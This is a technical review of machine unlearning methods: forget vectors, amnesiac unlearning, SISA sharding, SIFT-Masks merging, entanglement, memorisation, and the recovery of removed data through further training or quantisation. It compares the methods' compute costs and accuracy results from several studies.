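A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. All the figures in the table are estimates based on this rule for a model with 7 billion parameters, assuming 60 tokens per TOFU question-answer pair and five training passes over the pairs.

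| Procedure | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Resuming 300 billion tokens before the end | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Retraining on 3,600 TOFU pairs | 1.08 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Forget vector and retain vector, 400 pairs each | 240,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Forget vector, 400 pairs | 120,000 | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |

In the TOFU experiments, the model is trained on the fictional authors last, so removing some of them doesn't require repeating the original training run, which takes about 33 million times as much computation as the forget vector. To remove 20 of the 200 authors, a developer can go back to the checkpoint before TOFU and train on the 3,600 pairs about the other authors. That is nine times as many pairs as the 400 needed for the forget vector, or 4.5 times as many if a retain vector is trained on another 400.

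Searching for good scales reduces the saving further. Rezaei and colleagues tried up to 25 combinations of α and β for Model State Arithmetic (MSA), which measures its vectors from a clean checkpoint. Answering a question takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the model answers 120 questions for each combination, the total saving falls from 4.5 to 3.6, and with 800 questions it falls to 1.7. Retraining needs no such search because it repeats a known procedure.

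MSA therefore saves a lot of computation only when much training followed the clean checkpoint. If the forget set entered training 300 billion tokens before the end, resuming training from that point would take over a million times as much computation as calculating the two vectors. Rezaei and colleagues argue that a feasible method's running time must grow with the forget set and not with the whole training set, and MSA meets this condition. However, their main accuracy results come from models trained on the forget set last, where retraining takes little computation. They used older checkpoints only to measure the vector. Nobody has yet shown good accuracy when the saving would be a millionfold.

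### Measured running times

Tang and colleagues timed the methods for image classifiers on a single H100 GPU. They did not time retraining, but their training schedules allow an estimate. Ten epochs of the relabelling method Random Label took 110 seconds on CIFAR-100, including about 7 seconds of test-set evaluation. Retraining from pretrained weights takes 50 epochs on slightly less data, so it should take about 500 seconds. The times below are for networks with pretrained weights.

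| Method | Work required | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated task vector | 5 epochs on the forget set | 4 s | 18 s |
| NegMerge with three vectors | 15 epochs on the forget set | 11 s | 54 s |
| Projection (*Deep Unlearning*) | Forward passes on up to 10,000 images | 8 s | 22 s |
| UNMERGE | One or two forward passes on the data | 8–26 s | 71–105 s |
| Random Label and SalUn | 10 epochs on all the data | 110–112 s | 666–671 s |
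| Retraining (estimate) | 50 epochs on the retain set | 500 s | 3,000 s |

On CIFAR-100, the negated task vector is about 125 times faster than retraining, UNMERGE is 19 to 60 times faster, and the two relabelling methods are four to five times faster. NegMerge's time depends on the number of vectors. Experiments with NegMerge used up to 30, which would take as long as relabelling if each vector took as long as the single negated task vector.

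Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision Transformer for only ten epochs. Random Label and SalUn also ran for ten epochs, taking 472 and 474 seconds, so they probably saved no time over retraining from the public checkpoint. UNMERGE took 21 to 34 seconds. On TOFU, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, UNMERGE took 43 seconds to collect its statistics, while the competing methods trained for 70 to 290 seconds.

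On the first request, UNMERGE reads the retain set as well as the forget set, so it does not meet Rezaei and colleagues' condition. Reading the data and calculating the directions take more than 95 percent of its running time, while solving for the vector takes less than a second. Tang and colleagues note that a developer can store the retain statistics and reuse them for later requests on the same model. For a large language model, even one forward pass over all the training data would take a third of the computation of the original training run, so the developer would have to use a sample.

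These times cover one run at settings already chosen. For the negated task vector, Tang and colleagues tried 28 combinations of learning rate and α on the first task, then refined α. Only changing the learning rate required new fine-tuning.

### Stored weights and access to data

The negated task vector needs the least: only the final model and the forget set. MSA also needs a clean checkpoint, saved before the model trained on the forget set. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so a hundred take 1.4 terabytes, which is little for a developer who trains such models. It is harder to keep a record of when each document entered training, which the developer needs to identify a clean checkpoint.

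The need for retain data is a greater obstacle for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and never had the original training set. The company can still compute a forget vector, but MSA without a retain vector failed the forget-quality test on the largest TOFU task. UNMERGE needs retain data because nearly all its advantage comes from the term that protects the retain set.

Every method in the table also needs the forget set, so the company has to keep the data until the edit is finished. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) notes that European law allows up to a month for erasure, which is enough time for any of these edits.

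### Choosing α without a retrained model

For most of the accuracy figures on forget vectors, researchers used a retrained model to choose the vector's scale. A developer without that model needs another way to tell how much forgetting is enough.

The target is clearest when removing a whole class, since a network that never saw the class almost never predicts it. The developer can then use Tang and colleagues' rule, which is to take the smallest α that lowers accuracy on the forget set to 1 percent. Testing each α takes one forward pass over the forget set, because the vector doesn't depend on α. The rule was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet than on the trees task, but on the other two groups of CIFAR-100 classes it came within 0.012 of the best tug-of-war score in all nine reported cases. The rule from *Deep Unlearning*, which also needs no retrained model, came within 0.006 of the best score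 on trees.

For a data-level request, the model's accuracy on unseen examples of the same kind is usually a better target for accuracy on the forgotten examples than zero, because a retrained model has not seen the forgotten examples either. Tang and colleagues' experiments with 2,500 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images support this. The retrained network classified 74.9 percent of the forgotten images and 74.7 percent of the test images correctly. With pretrained weights, the figures were 84.6 and 84.0 percent.

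The same idea works for text, where the developer can increase α until a membership inference attack no longer distinguishes the forget set from similar unseen texts. Such texts are easy to find for news articles but not for a famous novel. As the earlier example with two parameters showed, a change to the weights can meet this target and still be a bad edit, so the developer has to check performance on retained material separately.

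Reusing α from an earlier request takes even less compute, but it works only if the requests are similar. Tang and colleagues changed α by at most 0.5 when moving from one group of classes to another. But in Rezaei and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the best α for one checkpoint fell by more than half between the smallest TOFU task and the largest.

### Keeping a record of training

A developer who expects removal requests can prepare for them during training. Graves and colleagues propose saving the change in the weights after every batch, along with a list of the examples in each batch. To delete an example, the developer subtracts the changes from all the batches that contained it:

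θ_edited = θ_D − (sum of the recorded changes from those batches).

Graves and colleagues call this amnesiac unlearning. Each recorded change is in effect a forget vector measured when the model saw the data, so there is no α to choose and no old checkpoint to distort the direction. But the change also contains the influence of every other example in the batch. They explain that the result also differs from the retrained model, because the deleted batches affected later changes, which stay in the weights.

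The method is suited to removing a few examples. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, each image appears in one of 391 batches per epoch. If the forget set is a random 5 percent of the images, 99.9 percent of the batches contain at least one of them, and subtracting the updates from those batches would undo nearly the whole training run. Graves and colleagues recommend some further fine-tuning when a removal request affects many batches.

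They acknowledge that the record takes up a lot of storage but argue that storing it usually costs less than retraining. This is doubtful for large language models. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes a million updates, and at 14 gigabytes each, the full record would take up 14 petabytes. A developer can save space by recording only the updates from batches that contain data people might later want removed.

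He, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPOBLIVIATE*, need much less storage because they divide the training data into blocks and save the model only after each block. Suppose the example to be deleted is in block d of B. The developer restores the model from before block d, removes the example, and retrains until the deleted example no longer has a noticeable effect on how each new block changes the weights. If this happens after block d + t, the final model is

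θ_edited = θ_retrained up to block d+t + (θ_B − θ_{d+t}).

The term in brackets is the change that the remaining blocks made in the original run, so the developer can add it without training on those blocks again. This helps when much training followed the clean checkpoint, though the result is approximate. For a single deleted example, the method was 13.7 times faster than full retraining on ImageNet and 75 times faster on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. When the forget set was 1 percent of the data, the method was only about 5.6 times faster on SVHN, a saving of 82 percent of the retraining time.

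### Sharded training

Other designs guarantee exact unlearning by limiting which weights an example can affect in the first place. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known one, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

1. Split the training data into separate shards and train one model on each.
2. Within each shard, introduce the data in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
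3. To classify an input, let all the models vote.
4. To delete an example, restore the weights from before its slice and retrain that one model from there without the example.

The models for the other shards were never trained on the deleted example, and the restored weights were saved before training reached it, so the unlearning is exact. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this design with 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices.

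| Data | Deletion requests | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 | Under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The speed-ups are far below 20 because several requests usually affect several shards. Eight randomly placed examples fall into 6.7 different shards on average, so sharding alone would give a speed-up of about 3, and the rest comes from slicing. Sixty examples would affect 19 of the 20 shards, which agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. A company that can predict which users are likely to ask for deletion can reduce retraining by placing their data accordingly.

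Accuracy drops on ImageNet because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Starting every model from a pretrained network reduced the drop on complex tasks to about 2 points, but deletion then does not remove what the pretrained network learned. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that accuracy also tends to be notably low if the shards contain different kinds of data.

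Sharding also means that each query takes more computation, since it goes through all 20 models. He et al. compared their method with SISA at equal storage. Retraining speed was about the same, but their single model answered queries 32.5 times faster on average.

### Merging vectors that users can withdraw

Averaging the weights of the separate models would avoid having to run them all. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, use this to make subtraction exact. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each user's data, add up the resulting task vectors, and apply the average. Unlike in joint training, no user's vector depends on anyone else's data, so subtracting one from the sum leaves exactly the sum that the other users would have produced.

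Kuo and colleagues store only the sum of the vectors, not the individual ones. When a user leaves, they repeat that user's fine-tuning and subtract the result. The second run has to reproduce the first exactly, which requires the same random seed, deterministic software and an identical computing environment. It also requires the user's data, so a company that has deleted the data can't remove its influence this way.

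Plain averaging works badly with many users, as each vector is diluted and the others interfere with it. With 200 TOFU authors, the averaged model did no better than a model with no fine-tuning on them. Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, solves this with a small file for each user:

1. Before any training, choose a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight in the model.
2. During each user's fine-tuning, set any entry of the task vector with the wrong sign to zero.
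3. Save a mask that records, with one bit per weight, which entries are not zero. Add the vector to the sum and discard it.
4. To answer a user's query, apply the average vector only at the weights marked in that user's mask.

Suppose the chosen signs are (+, −, +), Anna's vector is (0.4, −0.2, 0) and Ben's is (0.2, 0, 0.6). Their average is (0.3, −0.1, 0.3). Anna's mask removes the third entry, so her queries use (0.3, −0.1, 0). If Ben leaves, the company recomputes his vector, subtracts it from the sum and deletes his mask, which leaves only Anna's vector.

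Earlier masking methods compared each user's vector with the merged one, so removing one user could change everyone's mask. With 500 users and 20 training steps each, deleting one user under those methods requires 9,980 steps to rebuild the other 499 vectors. SIFT-Masks requires only 20 steps because its masks depend only on the random signs and the user's own data.

Kuo and colleagues report up to 250 times less computation than retraining a single model on all the remaining data. They measure computation by how many users' data the company must train on again if all 500 leave one at a time, which is about 125,000 for central retraining and 499 for merging. The reduction is smaller when measured in training steps. Central training took at most 800 steps, 40 times as many as one deletion under SIFT-Masks. But SIFT-Masks needs 10,000 steps of initial training instead of 800, so it reduces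 total computation only after about 12 separate deletions. If the company handles requests in batches, that point comes later, because a single central run can serve a whole batch.

The largest test covered 2,500 Reddit users and used LoRA adapters on FLAN-T5-Large, a language model with about 700 million parameters. The task was to identify which forum a comment came from.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
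|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each user | 86% | 95 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3.01 GB |
| Central training | 74% | 0.038 GB |
| Plain averaging | 59% | 0.038 GB |

A company with room for 95 gigabytes would do better to keep the adapters separate, because it would get higher accuracy and could delete a user's influence by deleting a file. Merging makes more sense when the vectors are large. Without LoRA, for example, the separate models would have taken about 7 terabytes.

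SIFT-Masks beat central training here because Reddit users post similar comments in different forums, and a mask adapts the model to one person's habits. Central training was more accurate on StackOverflow, where users' questions have more in common. Using SIFT-Masks also requires knowing whose mask to apply. In a test on the BBC articles from MUSE, each article had its own mask, which was selected by matching the words in the question to an article. SIFT-Masks scored 48.6 on questions about retained articles, compared with 33.1 for plain averaging and 55.0 for an ordinary model retrained without the forget set. Its privacy leak was zero by construction, because the edited model is identical to the one SIFT-Masks would have produced without the deleted articles, though not to the ordinary retrained model, which scored higher in this test.

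Removing a user's vector also covers only fine-tuning. If the pretrained model had already learned from the user's posts, that influence remains in the weights even after the company removes the vector exactly.

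## Forget sets that cannot be isolated

Subtracting a vector can remove a forget set cleanly only if the set has directions in the network that the retain set doesn't share. In any one layer, the edit changes the output for an input x by −α·v_f·x. Suppose x comes from a forgotten photograph and lies exactly halfway between the inputs a and b from two retained photographs. Then

v_f·x = ½·v_f·a + ½·v_f·b.

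If the edit leaves the outputs for a and b unchanged, both terms on the right are zero, so the output for x doesn't change either. The same is true of any weighted sum of retained inputs. An edit that preserves the outputs for the retain set can therefore change the output for x only through the part of x that lies outside the span of the retained inputs.

If the forget set contains every picture of a tree, the features that only trees share provide directions specific to that set. But if half of the trees stay in the retain set, both sets share these directions, which researchers call entanglement. The forgotten trees then differ from the retained ones only in the details of individual photographs, and a vector built from a few common directions misses most of those details.

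The negated task vector also uses only the final model and the forget set, which may not determine the retrained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) gives examples in which two data sets share a subset that hides the difference between them. In an invented example, a model stores only the largest number in its training data. It stores 12 whether it was trained on 3, 5 and 12 or on 3, 8 and 12. Retraining without the 12 gives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but a method that uses only the model and the forget set can't determine which is right. It needs a clean checkpoint, retain data, or a model that has stored more about its training data.

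### Forgetting half of the trees

Tang and colleagues tested a forget set with no directions of its own. They randomly chose 1,250 of the 2,500 tree pictures in CIFAR-100's training data, about half of each of the five tree classes, and left the rest in the retain set. A network retrained without the chosen pictures recognises them about as well as new tree pictures, and it still recognises almost all of the retained ones. The table shows the results for networks trained from scratch. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

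| Model | Forgotten trees | Retained trees | New trees | Tug-of-war, all images | Tug-of-war, trees only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 70.64% | 99.92% | 66.40% | 1 | 1 |
| No edit | 99.92% | 100.00% | 73.80% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| UNMERGE, PCA | 72.08% | 72.40% | 45.80% | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| NegGrad+ | 71.60% | 71.12% | 44.20% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Random Label | 88.72% | 99.92% | 67.40% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
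| SalUn | 87.44% | 99.36% | 68.40% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

UNMERGE, which solves for the forget vector layer by layer, lowered accuracy similarly on both halves. It weakened the network's concept of a tree instead of removing the influence of particular pictures. It still had the best tug-of-war score, 0.97. With pretrained weights, its best variant scored 0.94, about the same as NegGrad+.

The score hides the damage because it averages over all 100 classes. The retained trees are only 2.6 percent of the retain set, so a loss of 27.5 points on them lowers retain accuracy by 0.7 points. Trees are 5 percent of the test images, so a gap of 20.6 points on them lowers test accuracy by one point. The last column applies the same formula to Tang and colleagues' accuracies for the three groups of trees alone. On that measure, UNMERGE does worse than the unedited network. The same is true with pretrained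 weights, where UNMERGE's best variant scores 0.59 and the unedited network scores 0.74.

No method reproduced the results of retraining. The relabelling methods, Random Label and SalUn, preserved accuracy on the retained trees but left accuracy on the forgotten ones 17 to 18 points too high. They also made the forgotten pictures easier to detect, with membership inference accuracies of 0.84 and 0.83 respectively, compared with 0.70 for the retrained network.

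### Forgetting random images

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues drew a forget set of 2,500 images at random from all 100 classes. These images share no subject, so meeting a data-level request means removing only what the network memorised about each one. The unedited network, which recognises nearly all of them, already scores 0.73 when trained from scratch and 0.84 with pretrained weights.

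UNMERGE had almost no effect. On networks trained from scratch, its PCA variant left accuracy on the images to be forgotten at 99.64 percent, while retraining without them lowers it to 74.92 percent. Poor tuning doesn't explain this, because across 60 settings, accuracy on the images to be forgotten and the retained images fell together at every scale. With pretrained weights, matching the retrained network's accuracy on the images to be forgotten lowered accuracy on the retained images by 13 points.

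SalUn scored well on the tug-of-war measure for networks trained from scratch (0.96), but attack accuracy across both kinds of network was 0.84 to 0.88 for SalUn and Random Label, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 after retraining. Nearly unedited networks score 0.50, so the attack apparently measures how well an outsider can distinguish forgotten images from retained ones. Training on wrong labels had made the forgotten images easier to distinguish, so a company that handled deletion requests this way could reveal whose data it had been asked to delete.

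### A score calculated before the edit

Tang and colleagues propose a separability score that warns of such cases in advance. UNMERGE has to find the forget and retain directions in each layer anyway, and the score uses only these:

S = (share of the forget inputs' variance that the forget directions capture) × (1 − average overlap between forget and retain directions)

A high score means that a few directions describe the forget set well and that the retain set makes little use of them.

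| Forget set | Variance captured | Overlap | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 trees, from scratch | 0.438 | 0.611 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-100 random images, from scratch | 0.421 | 0.832 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-100 trees, pretrained | 0.629 | 0.729 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-100 random images, pretrained | 0.281 | 0.755 | 0.069 |
| Tiny ImageNet dogs and cats, from scratch | 0.252 | 0.628 | 0.094 |

Within CIFAR-100, whole classes score about 2.4 times as high as random images, but scores are not comparable across data sets. Whole classes in Tiny ImageNet score between 0.07 and 0.10, close to the value for random CIFAR-100 images, yet Tang and colleagues found that UNMERGE could remove them. They suggest dividing a forget set's score by the score of a random subset of the same size from the same data, which takes one more forward pass. They report this ratio only for CIFAR-100, so it is untested on Tiny ImageNet.

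A developer also can't use the score to judge whether the edit suits the request. Half of the tree pictures scored 0.17, the same as the full set, because they represent the concept equally well. That is useful to know for a concept-level request, but for a data-level request the score would have been a reason to make an edit that did more harm than good.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) also estimates difficulty before any unlearning, but for single examples, using signals from the model's internal circuits.

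### Two meanings of a hard forget set

The first study of what makes some forget sets harder than others came from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, which also introduced the tug-of-war score. They measured entanglement in the features that an image classifier computes just before its output:

ES = (V_r + V_f) / ½(‖μ_r − μ‖² + ‖μ_f − μ‖²)

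Here μ_r and μ_f are the means of the retain and forget images, and μ is the mean of all the training images. V_r and V_f are the average squared distances of each set's images from that set's mean. If the two sets have nearly the same mean, as happens with a random forget set, the denominator is close to zero and the score is very high.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. Every unlearning method scored worse on the highly entangled sets than on the least entangled ones, and scores dropped most for the relabelling methods. The researchers' explanation is that a forgotten image often has close neighbours in the retain set, so teaching the network a wrong label for that image spreads the label to them too.

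The other factor was memorisation, measured with Feldman's score. The unedited model was already close to the retrained one on the 3,000 least memorised images, but far from it on the 3,000 most memorised, where most methods also did worse. Random Label and SalUn did better on the most memorised images because they lower accuracy sharply, and a retrained model also gets those images wrong. On ordinary images, the same drop moves them away from the retrained model.

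A real forget set usually contains examples with different levels of memorisation. Zhao and colleagues built one from CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images each of low, medium and high memorisation, and treated the groups in that order. They did nothing for the low group, fine-tuned on the retain set for the medium group and used SalUn for the high group. This scored 0.965, while the best single method applied to the whole set scored 0.849. Splitting the set at random made every method they tried worse, so the benefit came from sorting by memorisation.

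Triantafillou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to differential privacy, a way of training that strictly limits the effect of any one example. A model trained this way needs essentially no edit when one person asks to have one record removed.

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead searched for the worst possible forget set. They objected to the usual tests with random images because the results vary a lot from one set to the next and are a poor guide to the worst case. Their search solves two nested problems. The inner one unlearns a candidate forget set, and the outer one changes the candidate so that the model's loss on it after unlearning is as low as possible. The resulting set contains the images that the model still classifies correctly after an attempt to forget them.

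On CIFAR-10, accuracy on these sets was also highest after exact retraining, and retraining without them did not hurt accuracy on other images. The network evidently learns the same things from the rest of the data. So the worst-case sets of Fan and colleagues resemble the poorly memorised images that Zhao and colleagues found easiest to forget. Fan and colleagues call a set hard if the model keeps recognising it, which is a problem only for a concept-level request. For a data-level request, the right test is that of Zhao and colleagues, who call a set hard if the edited model ends up far from the retrained one.

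The same difference probably explains an apparently contrary result in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026). In small experiments with 25 examples to forget and 25 to keep, stronger memorisation made gradient ascent raise the loss on the forget set faster. The experiments did not measure how close the model came to a retrained one, and memorised examples can be hard to remove accurately even when their loss rises quickly.

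Zhao and colleagues varied entanglement by choosing different images, which may also have differed in other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to forget. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. They let biology articles change only these reserved parameters for a share of training that ranged from none to all, depending on the model. The larger the share, the more the model's features for biology differed from those for other subjects.

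They then applied three unlearning methods and compared the models at the same increase in loss on biology. With two of the methods, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on retained subjects as the most disentangled models. With the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. These results are the best evidence that entanglement itself causes collateral damage, but the special training also concentrated biology in a few parameters, which alone may have made it easier to remove. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues tested subtracting a forget vector.

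### Facts that appear often in pretraining

For language models, the number of times a fact appears in the training data also matters. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) studied this in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. Such an analysis is effectively impossible for most language models because their developers don't disclose the data (Ai2, *Machine unlearning with Olmo*, 2025).

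The researchers collected questions about capitals, book authors and assorted Wikipedia facts. They counted how often the two names in each fact occur within 200 tokens of each other. China and Beijing occur together 28 million times, while Aruba and Oranjestad occur together 44,000 times. The median count in the frequent group was 357 times that in the rare group for capitals, and 172 times for books.

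They tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and training the model to answer "I don't know". Each method also trained the model on facts of medium frequency to limit damage. For the same loss of general usefulness, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones. Even where it stopped answering questions about frequent facts, it kept at least 99 percent of its original performance when asked whether the correct answer was true or false.

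Well-known countries differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, so Krishnan and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 fictional biographies. One group of people had ten times as many biographies as another. After gradient ascent on questions about employers, the smallest model answered fewer than 20 percent correctly for both groups. But when completing biographies, it got the employer's name right about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group. Larger models did just as badly on the questions but completed more of the biographies correctly. Refusal training left biography completion accuracy above 98 percent for both groups.

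Krishnan and colleagues did not test forget vectors, but frequent facts are likely to be hard to remove with those too. A negated task vector contains little information about facts the model already knows this well. A clean checkpoint would have to predate the first mention of Beijing in the training data, so it would come from too early in training to give a good vector.

For a data-level request, some of this resistance is correct. The forget sets in these experiments are lists of questions, and the facts needed to answer them also appear in many other texts. A model retrained without the listed questions would still learn from those texts that Beijing is the capital of China.

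### Facts that the retain set also supports

A news article and a Wikipedia page may both report that an earthquake of magnitude 6.2 struck Tokyo on a Monday. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show what should happen if the newspaper wants its article removed. Under this data-level request, the model should lose the article's wording and anything only that article reported. It should keep the place, day and magnitude, because a model retrained without the article would learn them from Wikipedia. If a developer instead supplied the article as a sample and asked for the model to lose all knowledge of the earthquake, the model should forget the magnitude too.

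DUSK is a benchmark for the data-level case. It consists of five documents about 120 fictional professors, each document in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more that appear nowhere else. The task is to make the model forget one document. A perfect edit removes its 12 unique professors and its phrasing, but keeps the 60 shared professors and the 48 who appear only in the other documents.

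Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods. Most could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to remove its unique facts without damaging the shared ones. A forget vector could have the same problem, because fine-tuning on the document strengthens both kinds of facts and subtracting the change weakens both. A retain vector trained on the other four documents might restore the shared facts, since those documents contain them too.

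Shared facts also complicate membership inference. Even after perfect removal, the model predicts the deleted document better than an unseen one, because half of the professors appear in both the deleted document and the retain set. An attack that scores above chance therefore does not prove that removal failed.

Even in TOFU, whose authors are fictional, the forget set has some overlap with the remaining data. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without the forgotten authors still correctly answered a considerable share of the questions about them, probably because the remaining authors' biographies are similar. Reducing that share to zero would therefore remove more than the forget set contributed.

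## Whether the removed data can be recovered

A model may stop reproducing a text while its weights are still shaped by it. Accuracy, forget quality and recover scores all measure outputs, so they show only whether the data still affects what the model produces. A model retrained without the forget set has no trace of that data in its weights. Researchers can test an edited model's weights by training it a little further and checking whether the removed knowledge returns, which is called relearning. If the edited model relearns much more than a retrained model learns from the same training, the edit hid the knowledge without deleting it.

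### Knowledge that returns without the forget set

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this test on small image classifiers. They chose classifiers because it was feasible to retrain them, and because it is hard to say exactly which knowledge a language model should have lost. In their main experiment, they tried to make a ResNet-18 forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures in CIFAR-10's training data. These were unusual pictures, which a network tends to misclassify unless it has been trained on them.

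After unlearning, many of the edited networks classified about half of the forgotten airplane pictures correctly, much like the retrained network. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the networks further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100 percent in several of the edited networks but stayed at about 50 percent in the retrained one. The retain set can't have taught the networks to classify these pictures, or the retrained network would have improved too, so the information must have remained in the edited weights.

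The effect was strongest for SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones; Circuit Breakers, which does the same to its internal activations; and Random Relabeling, which trains on wrong labels. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew the 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes. A simple membership inference attack did not detect the effect, scoring near chance on almost every edited network.

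The contrast disappears for ordinary pictures, because a network retrained without them already classifies nearly all of them correctly and has almost nothing to relearn. It also disappeared for airplanes chosen at random, most of which are ordinary. The failure therefore concerns memorised examples, which are also the ones where a request to remove particular data requires a real change to the model.

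Developers often continue training a model on data they already have, and the experiment suggests that this routine training could bring back data they believe they have deleted, even without an attacker.

### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predict whether forgotten data will return. One is the distance between the edited and original weights, ‖θ_edited − θ_D‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights only a short distance.

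The other property is linear mode connectivity. It concerns the models on the straight line between the original and the edited one:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_D + t·θ_edited, for t from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high along the whole line between their weights, and separated by a barrier if it collapses somewhere along that line. A barrier separated the original network from the retrained one, even though both started from the same initial weights, but none separated the original from the network edited with SCRUB. Two methods with some resistance to relearning, Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, did produce a barrier. Both train on the retain set while shrinking the weights.

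These findings led to three new methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with an extra term that rewards distance from the original model.
- CBFT (connectivity-based fine-tuning) creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and the edited model.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the older methods. CBFT created a larger barrier than other methods but resisted relearning less than those two, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider distance a more reliable predictor of resistance than barrier size. They also tested TAR, which was designed to protect language models against further training, and it added no resistance.

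They repeated the test on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten pictures.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training on retain data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.53% | 63.53% |
| SCRUB | 85.71% | 93.40% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.03% | 78.86% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.42% | 73.87% |

The new methods ended closer to the retrained network than SCRUB did, but both were still at least 10 points above it. SCRUB had also forgotten little in the first place, so this is weaker evidence of relearning than the CIFAR-10 result.

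The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. In the main experiments, unlearning took about 2.5 hours and the original training took 3, so there is little reason to unlearn instead of retraining. Weight Distortion is still useful because it works quickly. After a single epoch of unlearning on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 43.5 percent, and further training raised it only to 61.1 percent. After one epoch of Catastrophic Forgetting, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was still 100 percent. The settings may not carry over between networks, since Weight Dist Reg became easy to reverse on the larger ResNet-34 when the researchers reused the settings from ResNet-18.

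The distance the weights move can't fully explain resistance to recovery. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing the network's outputs. Further training would then bring back the same knowledge. Distance probably predicted resistance in these experiments because the methods that moved the weights far also disrupted the knowledge stored in them.

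### What this suggests for forget vectors

Besides the methods above, Siddiqui and colleagues tested NegGrad+ and three methods that weaken or delete weights and then train on the retain set. They did not test negated task vectors, so any conclusion about forget vectors drawn from their results is an inference.

By both predictors, subtraction looks easy to reverse. It moves the weights by α·‖v_f‖, and engineers try to keep this distance small to protect the rest of the model. Tang and colleagues' UNMERGE penalizes the size of the vector, and NegMerge leaves at least 90 percent of the weights unchanged. The edited model is also likely to be linearly connected to the original. The models on the line between them have smaller values of α, and damage to retained knowledge usually grows with α, so if the edited model is still accurate, they should be too.

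A short edit can still remove the data's influence if it moves the weights in the right direction. In the earlier two-parameter example, subtracting the clean-checkpoint vector moves the model from (0.10, 0.50) to (−0.04, 0.36). Further training on the retain set then takes it to (0, 0), the retrained model, and raises the forget loss from 0.75 to 1, so the extra training completes the removal instead of reversing it. Most of the long distance to a retrained network comes from the randomness of training, so that distance doesn't show that deletion requires a long move.

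To settle whether the removed data can be recovered, researchers could train the edited model and the retrained model on the same retain data and measure whether the edited model recovers more of the forget set. The TOFU benchmark would suit this test.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a language model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this can partly restore forgotten knowledge. The experiments used both parts of MUSE and six unlearning methods, which were gradient ascent, NPO and four versions of these that also protect general usefulness. None of the six subtracts a task vector.

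The proposed explanation is again that the edits are small. Suppose quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. A move to 0.58 would survive, because 0.58 rounds to 0.6. The paper's suggested remedy is a higher learning rate, which makes the changes larger.

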